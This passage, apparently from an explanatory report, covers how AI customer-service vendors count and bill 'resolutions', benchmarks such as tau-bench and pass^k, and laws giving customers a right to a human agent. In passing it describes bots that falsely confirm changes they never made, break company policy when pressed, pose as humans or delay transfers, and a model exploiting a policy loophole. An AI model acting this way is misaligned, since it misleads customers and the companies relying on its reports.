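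Zendesk told customers to expect the rate to rise, and it still bills only for the cases its model approves. It also shows the two kinds separately, so a manager can work out the old rate. But people outside the support department are likely to see only the headline rate. Tom Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, told Tutova that AI resolves 80% to 90% of interactions at its most advanced customers. He didn't define a resolution, and these formulas could easily produce rates 15 points apart.

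Ada's figure differs because its formula, given in Ada's *Performance reports*, leaves out conversations in which nobody asked for help. Leaving them out is reasonable, since they give the bot nothing to solve, but it makes Ada's bot look better than an equally good one whose rate includes them.

The bills differ too. If each vendor's bot produced exactly these 1,000 chats, and the company paid list prices without base fees or allowances, the costs would be:

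| | Chats charged | Total | Cost per case actually solved | Paid for unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 per outcome | 650 | $643.50 | $1.21 | $118.80 |
| Zendesk, $1.50 per resolution | 500 | $750 | $1.42 | $45 |
| Salesforce Help Agent, $2 per resolution | 650 | $1,300 | $2.45 | $240 |

Fin charges for 120 failures and Zendesk for 30, but Fin still costs less per solved case because its price is lower. The table shows why a buyer should compare vendors' definitions of a solved case as well as their prices. It doesn't show which vendor is the best value, because real bots solve different shares of cases.

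When Zendesk's model wrongly counts a chat as solved, the company using it pays $1.50 for an unsolved case. When the model wrongly rejects a solved chat, which happens 60 times in the example, Zendesk isn't paid for its work. Either way, the sums are tiny compared with what the customer may lose. Someone whose bank bot failed to open a dispute over an $84 charge could lose all $84, and a contract clause about a 99-cent fee won't compensate them.

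### Cases that a human agent finishes

Since May 2026 Zendesk has had a separate category, "assisted escalation", for cases that a bot starts and a human agent finishes. It charges nothing for them, even if the bot identified the customer and collected the details. Its earlier model also charged only for fully automated resolutions, and Zendesk says the main change is that its reports now include cases the bot handled partly. BBN's audits of phone menus, the older equivalent of these counts, gave such partial help a value. They credited a menu with saving 15 seconds of a human agent's time for each account number it took, or about 13 cents at 52 cents a minute.

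A vendor that earns nothing once a human agent takes over has a reason to build a bot that is slow to transfer customers. The buyer can limit this by writing its own rules for transfers. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, a trade article, warns that people start gaming any measure once money depends on it, and advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing.

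Fin deals with the problem by charging for some transfers. A successful handover costs $0.99 if it ends a procedure that the company wrote for the bot, such as collecting the facts about a damaged parcel and then passing them to the claims team. The handover is free if the company instead puts its instruction to transfer customers in the general rules for the whole account, even when the customer reaches the same team.

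In November 2026 Zendesk announced a plan that goes further, Zendesk Unlimited. Instead of a fee for each staff account, a company pays from $0.99 for each eligible issue resolved in a conversation, "whether by AI, a human, or both", as Tutova reports. Zendesk also promises to check the quality of each outcome before charging. The plan is in early access and the older ones remain on sale, so Zendesk charges about a dollar for a case that a human agent finishes on the new plan and nothing for the same case on an older one.

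Companies pay Zendesk even for cases their own staff solve, but part of that dollar replaces the old account fees. This also benefits customers, because Zendesk earns the same whether a person or the bot solves the problem. The company that employs the human agents still has a reason to keep customers away from them, since it pays their wages.

### Checking the database instead of the conversation

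A bot that tells a customer "your exchange is booked" has either booked it or not. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), at the customer service software company Sierra, built a test called *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench") around this fact. It covers an online shop and an airline, and each task works as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer. It has a hidden description of who the customer is and what they want, and reveals the details as the conversation goes on.
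2. The bot under test has a written policy and a set of tools that can look up and change records in a database. The policy might forbid changes to the cheapest tickets, for example, or require the customer's explicit agreement before any change.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation or the bot transfers it to a person.
4. A program compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the bot gave the customer a particular piece of information, such as a price.

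The bot passes only if everything matches. It fails if it politely claims to have made an exchange but the order hasn't changed, or if it gives in and makes a change the policy forbids. Neither Fin's 24-hour rule nor a model reading the transcript can reliably detect these failures.

The method requires knowing the right final state in advance, which is easy for an invented customer but hard for a real one. A company can still check its bot's confirmations against its own records.

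### Eight successes out of eight

A bot may handle a task correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because a language model doesn't produce the same words every time and the customer may phrase things differently. *τ-bench* therefore also reports pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. If every attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then

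pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A bot that is right nine times in ten has only a 43% chance of being right eight times in a row. This chance of succeeding every time is easy to confuse with pass@k, a common measure in programming tests, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same bot, pass@8 is over 99.99%. Pass@8 is useful when a programmer can try eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but a customer service bot can't discard an attempt that refunded the wrong order.

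Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

pass^k = the average, over all tasks, of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose a bot succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and nine of those ways leave out the failed attempt, so the estimate for this task is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%.

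This is well below 43%, though both calculations involve a 90% success rate. They differ because ten attempts are a small sample. A bot with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes succeed all ten times, which gives an estimate of 100%, and sometimes fewer than nine times. Over many such tasks, the estimates average 43%. Raising each observed rate to the eighth power would give too high an answer on average.

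Two bots can give good service to the same share of customers but have very different scores on pass^8, which measures how often a bot gets the same task right in all eight attempts. For example, one bot might have a 10% chance of failing each time it tries any task, while another always handles 90 of 100 tasks correctly and always fails at the other ten. Both fail one customer in ten, but the first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second has 90%. The second bot is easier to manage, because the company can find the ten tasks it fails at and send those customers straight to a person. With the first, the company can't tell which customers will need help, though someone who tries again will probably succeed.

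The 2024 results were between these extremes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to fail at every shop task, its pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸), so it must have handled some tasks quite reliably and others badly. Current models are far better, but a company that tries each kind of request only once before launching a bot could still miss occasional failures.

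### Harder tests and higher scores

In the original *τ-bench*, only the bot can change anything. But a phone company's customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting the phone or turning off airplane mode. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools too, so the bot has to explain what to do. Models did worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. Technical support agents have long had a similar problem, because even when they know the solution, they still have to get a worried caller to carry it out.

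When the test came out in June 2025, no model completed more than 49% of the phone-company tasks. In August OpenAI reported 97% for GPT-5. Scores this high make it hard to tell which of the best models is better, and some of the remaining failures may be mistakes in the test.

Salesforce's researchers built a different test, CRMArena-Pro, on realistic business records. It covers searching a database, finding facts in documents and call logs, following a set process, and keeping to company policy. Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* reports that leading models in 2025 completed about 58% of tasks when the request contained everything they needed, but 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 83% of the set-process tasks when requests were complete. In nine of 20 cases, the models did not gather all the information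 they needed. They were also poor at recognizing what to keep confidential.

The drop from 58% to 35% is the most useful result for customer service, because real customers rarely give all the details in their first message. The bank customer who asked "What is this $84 charge?" didn't say which card it was on. The scores are out of date as a guide to today's models.

Salesforce uses the results to argue that companies need its Agentforce platform instead of a bare model. To support this, it would have to run Agentforce on the same tasks. Salesforce instead reports in its article that Agentforce resolved 70% of an accounting firm's administrative chats during busy tax weeks. This rate can't be compared with 35% on a test, because the chats may have been much easier and a chat can count as resolved for any of the reasons in the vendors' contracts.

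### What the tests leave out

A simulated customer doesn't run out of time or patience, so it usually continues until it gets what its instructions specify or is clearly refused. A bot that takes 20 messages to change an address can therefore score as well as one that takes four, though many real customers would have left by the tenth. The tests could include simulated customers that leave after a certain number of unhelpful replies, with the limits taken from real chats.

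Patient customers may become more common. Eggemeier told Tutova that conversations between companies' bots and consumers' own AI assistants could make up most interactions next year. That forecast helps sell his new products, but if it is even partly right, simulated customers will resemble a growing share of real ones. Silence would also need to be interpreted differently, since an AI assistant won't get tired and leave after a bad answer.

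In a text test, the bot reads an account number exactly as the customer typed it. On the phone, it may mishear a digit, talk over the caller or stop listening during a pause. A model with a high text score may therefore not do as well with a caller on a noisy street. Companies should run the same tasks by voice, with different accents and background noise, and compare the final records.

**Errors in the answer key.** When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described an airline task from *τ²-bench* in which a passenger wanted to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, and the test expected a refusal. But the policy does allow passengers to upgrade, so the model offered to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The test marked this as a failure, although the model had followed the written rules. An airline might welcome the help or object to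 the loophole.

Benchmark errors can also inflate a bot's score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original *τ-bench*. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. A real customer who got no reply would be unlikely to consider the case solved. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 35% on the full set of airline tasks, less than the do-nothing program.

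*τ-bench* gives the bot a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but a transfer doesn't change the database. If the database should stay the same, the bot passes whether it explains the refusal, transfers the customer or says nothing. If the database should change, the bot fails if it transfers the customer instead of making the change. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the bot recognized a customer who needed a person.

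A company could test this with 100 invented cases, 20 of which need a human agent because they involve, for example, a suspected account theft. If the bot transferred 15 of those 20 and eight of the other 80, it would have missed a quarter of the customers who needed a person and needlessly transferred 10% of the rest. The company should report both figures, because a bot that transfers everybody reduces the first to zero and one that transfers nobody reduces the second to zero. It should also record how many messages the customer had to write before each transfer, since late transfers were associated with lower ratings at Alibaba.

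## California's right to a human agent and similar rules

From January 1, 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1609 (AB 1609) will give many customers something close to a right to reach a person. Contracts between companies and bot vendors settle who pays when a bot fails, but they give customers no such right. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2026. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) quotes him promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots".

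### What the law requires

GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide, and protects people whose account address is in California. Because coverage depends on revenue, a company that switches off its chatbot or has only a phone queue must still comply.

The main duties are these:

- A company may not present a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably take the bot for one, the company must disclose clearly that it isn't, in the medium the bot uses.
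- During regular customer service hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a human agent on every channel where the company offers service.
- Once a customer asks, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day.
- After the customer reaches someone, the company must make a good faith effort to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all the waiting under an hour.
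- A company that sells online and has a customer service phone line must post the number clearly on its website.

Companies have to give customers a simple way to ask for a person, but they don't have to make it visible. A company complies if customers can use "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". Typing "agent" would presumably count. The rule would have helped the man who pressed zero and repeated "agent" to an airline's phone menu without result, but it does less for a customer who sees no button and doesn't think of typing "agent".

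AB 1609's disclosure rule goes further than California's 2018 law, which banned bots that deliberately misled people about being artificial in order to sell something or win a vote. AB 1609 also covers customer service, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The owner of a bot called Jamie would break the rule if the bot claimed to be a person when a customer asked. But AB 1609 doesn't specify when a bot must disclose that it is artificial, and timing made a large difference in the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves before the conversation and to answer truthfully when asked. It stalled in a Senate committee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026).

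The disclosure rule covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", so it may not apply to scripted chatbots. That limit is sensible because few people would mistake a menu of buttons for a person.

### Who is exempt, and what a violation costs

Hospitals are exempt for almost everything they discuss with patients, including bills and insurance. Credit reporting agencies and lines that only other businesses or employees use are also exempt. Phone and water companies are exempt for services covered by the state utility regulator's service rules, as long as they follow those rules. A pharmacy can comply by returning a call within one business hour. Tax and benefits agencies aren't businesses, so a law like this one would not have applied to the phone queues at HMRC or Social Security.

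The law also excludes free services, by leaving "services or parts of services that offer a free option" alongside a paid one out of its definition of services. The legislature probably meant that a music app needn't staff a help desk for people who pay nothing. But the app's lawyers could try to argue that the exclusion also covers paying subscribers, because they use a service that has a free version.

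Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. A company pays up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each one after that. The text doesn't specify how to count violations. If 1,000 customers ask for a person and never get one, that might count as 1,000 violations, with a maximum penalty of $9,995,000, or as one violation for a single faulty system, with a maximum of $5,000. A company spends about $5,000 on 370 contacts with human agents at the median cost Moncus gives.

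A legislative analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) estimates that an eight-hour day in court costs prosecutors about $10,500, more than the penalty for any one violation. They are therefore likely to sue only when they can show many violations.

### How five minutes became fifteen

The bill began in January 2026 as a statement of intent and changed a good deal over the following months. CalMatters carries every version:

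| | March 19 | April | June 25 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | As in June |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest total hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| What the company owes | The result | A good faith effort | A good faith effort | A good faith effort |
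| Option to ask for a person | No standard | Clear and conspicuous | Simple, clear and conspicuous | Simple |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | $10,000 per violation | $5,000, then $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The words "good faith effort" probably matter more than the extra ten minutes. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the phrase significantly reduced the burden of compliance. In June the legislature added a definition: a company acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. If a customer waits 40 minutes, then, to prove a violation the prosecutor also has to show that the company's system was unreasonable.

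An earlier June version required a company that couldn't connect the customer in time to offer an appointment for a call within an hour, or within the first hour of the next business day. A version two weeks later allowed the call at any time within one business day.

Later versions dropped some less noticed provisions. The January outline called for tracking whether companies complied. The March version required a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach anyone, and let the state's attorney general write detailed rules. The April version required companies to estimate the wait. This might have helped companies, since stated times encouraged some people in Kagan's experiments to try a bot. It would also have let customers compare the estimate with their actual wait.

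The legislature also dropped its plan to make online companies open phone lines. A company without phone service on January 1, 2027 can continue without it if customers can promptly reach a person some other way. Until August, the cutoff was January 1, 2026. The later date gave companies a few months to close phone lines they didn't want, though nothing suggests that any have done so.

### The union's case

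District 9 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union whose members include call-center staff, sponsored the bill. *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), an announcement from Zbur's office, presented the bill as a remedy for endless holds and chatbot loops. The union added that people can lose more than time when they can't get through, since they may be calling about their health, a job or a basic need. A wider group of unions gave the example of someone who can't reach a pharmacist.

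The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis opens by stating that "everybody hates" chatbots. It cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more, so the law's 15 minutes is longer than most of them said they would accept. In an Ipsos survey reported in CalMatters, 88% of people said they prefer to talk to a human, and only 35% said chatbots solve their problems effectively.

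These surveys measure dislike, but a human agent may be no better at solving the problem. The Consumer Reports survey is more useful here because respondents reported whether they got help. Complaints to the CFPB show why customers need a way to reach a human agent, since the customer without an account couldn't get past the login screen by rephrasing the question. Designers will always miss some cases like this, and a human agent can at least notice that the system doesn't fit the customer's situation.

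The CWA union also wanted to protect jobs. After the signing, it described the bills it had backed as protection against surveillance and replacement by AI. AB 1609 offers only weak protection for jobs. It sets no minimum number of staff, so a company can still cut jobs if fewer customers ask for a person. The human agent can also be a contractor anywhere in the world. A bank could comply by using staff in Manila or freelancers who log in from home, like Klarna's.

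### The opponents' case

More than 20 business groups opposed the bill, including banks, insurers, car rental firms and technology companies. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the five-minute version "vastly infeasible" and predicted massive costs (CalChamber, 2026). *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment on the same version by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the time limits are too rigid and the enforcement too weak for the bill to achieve its own goals.

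The cost depends heavily on the limit. In an invented example, a company has 60 human agents who each take ten calls an hour, and 700 customers an hour ask for a person during a two-hour peak. The agents can serve only 600 an hour, so 200 people are waiting when the peak ends, and the last of them waits 20 minutes.

| Human agents at the peak | Longest wait | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 minutes | None |
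| 63 | About 13 minutes | 5% |
| 68 | Under 4 minutes | 13% |

The company needs three more people to meet a 15-minute limit and eight more to meet a five-minute one. The example leaves out hang-ups and the random bunching of calls, and a company with sharper peaks would need more people. Still, the objection that the limits were infeasible was much stronger in March than in September, particularly because a company can now book appointments for the overflow instead of hiring anyone.

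By May CalChamber accepted that the longer limits and the good faith standard were a meaningful improvement, but it objected that nobody knew how the attorney general would measure or audit good faith. This criticism is fair, but it conflicts with the coalition's other demands, because the reporting rules that would have settled the question would also have meant more work for the coalition's members.

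The opponents' most serious argument, made in a letter quoted in CalMatters, is that time limits push human agents to hurry and make it harder to put urgent or fraud cases first. The law limits only the wait, so a company with enough staff has no need to rush calls. But a company that won't hire more people can shorten its queue by shortening its calls, and managers who already watch average handling time know how to do that. Triage is also a problem, because someone whose account a thief is emptying should go ahead of someone with a question about a late fee, yet the same limit applies to both. The appointment option helps to some extent, because the bank can call the second customer the next day.

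Other objections applied only to an earlier version of the bill. InternetWorks, a group of online companies, argued that the bill required phone support and that offering a chatbot to even a few users would require a company to provide human support to everybody, including free users. The March version did require a phone line and applied only to companies with a chatbot, but the legislature had removed both provisions by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the argument in June.

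Chien's warning that the CFPB's planned single-button rule could lengthen waits also applies here. The size of any increase is hard to predict, because Kagan's experiments suggest that customers are more willing to try the bot first when they can reach a person quickly. The right will be expensive for companies with bad bots and long queues, which is roughly what its sponsors intended, but it might cost a company very little if its bot is good and its queue is short.

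A right to a human agent doesn't ensure that customers get their problems solved, a difficulty that neither side pressed very hard. Many customers at Vonage and at the Indian call center that Dukes and Zhu describe reached a human and still didn't get what they had called for. They needed a person or a bot with the authority to act. As bots improve, a human agent with a script and a $20 cap may become less useful than a bot that can open a dispute.

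### How to comply while customers wait

In June, CalChamber asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule, or only one able to resolve the customer's issue. Under the enacted text, any live representative seems to be enough. It defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support for the company, and it does not mention training or authority.

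A bank could arguably meet every time limit in the law and still leave a customer's problem unsolved. Suppose it has put a hold on a customer's money, and the customer asks the chatbot for a person at 3 p.m. on a Friday. The chatbot schedules a call for 3 p.m. on Monday. If Monday were a public holiday, the call could come on Tuesday. A human agent calls on time but can't release the money, and puts the customer on hold for 14 minutes to find a specialist. Nobody is free. The agent tries twice more, with holds of the same length, then promises that the specialist will send an e-mail. The customer has waited three days and spent 42 minutes on hold, and still can't get the money.

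A company could also try to use e-mail to get around the limits. The 15-minute rule doesn't apply if "the request or connection is made via electronic mail", a web form or voicemail. The exception makes sense for a customer who chooses to write, but the words "or connection" might also cover a chatbot that answers a request for a person by opening an e-mail thread. A court might well reject that reading, since the law also requires a way to request a person on every channel.

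A company could also choose a flattering measure. If it designs its system around an average wait of 15 minutes, many customers will wait much longer, though its managers may believe they are acting in good faith. Social Security's published average shows how much such a figure can differ from what callers experience. Similarly, a count of booked appointments would not reveal missed callbacks like Vonage's.

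These tricks are not hard to detect. A prosecutor could ask a company for four numbers:

- requests for a person, including those the bot answered with another question;
- the share of these customers who reached someone within 15 minutes;
- the share of appointments at which a human agent called on time;
- the share of customers who contacted the company again within a week about the same problem.

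The law doesn't require companies to keep such records. Investigators could also call a few dozen companies and time the calls, as a radio program's staff did with Paul English's shortcuts in 2005.

Software will make the handover to a human agent easier. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building such transfers into their AI products. The software can pass along the transcript so that customers don't have to repeat themselves, but the company still has to employ people to take over the conversations.

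### Spain, the European Union and China

Spain sets a stricter target than California for how quickly companies answer calls. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect at the end of December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt, so in early December 2026 the deadline was still a few weeks away. The law covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity. They can't rely on automated answering alone and must provide a person to any customer who asks for one. The target is to answer 95% of calls within three minutes, a fifth of California's limit. This is easier to audit than a good-faith requirement, but it leaves 5% of callers unprotected, and they could be the ones with the hardest problems.

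The Spanish law also sets a deadline for dealing with complaints, normally 15 working days. This requires more than access to a person, because a company that connects customers to agents but does nothing about their complaints will eventually miss the deadline. However, the company can still meet it by refusing the claim.

A 2023 European Union directive gives customers a narrower right to a human agent, covering financial contracts made at a distance, such as online loans. Member states had to apply it from June 19, 2026. If a lender uses a chatbot or another online tool to explain a product, the customer can ask for a person before signing, and afterward "in justified cases". The directive sets no maximum wait. It is best suited to a mistake like Air Canada's, where a customer is about to spend money based on a bot's explanation. A customer disputing a charge on a card they have held for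 years would have to rely on the vaguer "justified cases" provision.

The EU AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for its disclosure rule, Article 50. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule is close to California's test, but it covers companies of every size and puts the duty on whoever supplies the system. A bot can meet this disclosure requirement and still fail to resolve customers' problems.

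China's national standard on bots and human agents is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The standard could still have some influence if large companies write it into their contracts with call-center operators. But a company that disowns its bot's promises, as the one in Ji's case did, seems unlikely to change its practices to meet the standard.

### The federal call-center bill

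In 2025 two US senators proposed a bill covering both offshoring and automation. According to a trade-press summary quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill would require anyone answering a contact to disclose immediately where they are and whether they are AI. The customer could then ask for a transfer to a call center in the United States. As of June 2026, federal efforts in this area had not succeeded, according to the analysis.

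The bill would stop companies from using Western names to hide that a call center is in India, and callers would learn the agent's location even if software had changed the agent's accent. It would also protect American jobs more directly than AB 1609 does. There is little evidence that it would get more problems solved, and poor escalation like Dell's can happen in Texas too.

### Access to a person or an answer to the problem

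The rules line up with past failures as follows:

| Rule | Failure it addresses | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 | Menus and chatbots with no way out, long holds, bots that pose as people | Connect customers to someone with no authority |
| Spain's law | Long phone queues, complaints that nobody answers | Refuse the claim on time |
| EU directive on financial contracts | Bots that mislead people before they sign | Delay, since it sets no time limit |
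| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Bots that pose as people | Trap customers with a bot that identifies itself |
| China's standard | Poor handovers between bots and staff | Ignore it |
| US call-center bill | Hidden locations, bots that pose as people | Give the same scripted answers from Ohio |

Most of these rules regulate whether a customer can reach a person. Lawmakers have good reason to start with access, because it is easy to define and can be timed. They couldn't reasonably require companies to solve every problem, since some customers ask for things they aren't owed.

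Older rules for particular industries come closer to regulating the result, because they require the company to provide a specific thing the customer is entitled to. Regulation E gives a bank a deadline for investigating a wrong debit, whether the customer reported it to a person or, arguably, to a chatbot. The FTC's order required Vonage to provide an easy way to cancel, which didn't have to involve a human agent. California also has a general law requiring companies to make subscriptions easy to cancel.

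A legislature could extend that approach to customer service generally without deciding who deserves a refund. It could require companies to give each complaint a case number, decide it by a fixed date, explain any refusal, and let the customer appeal to someone who can change the decision. The bank in the example would then have had to release the customer's money or explain its refusal by a fixed date, whether a bot or a person took the first call.
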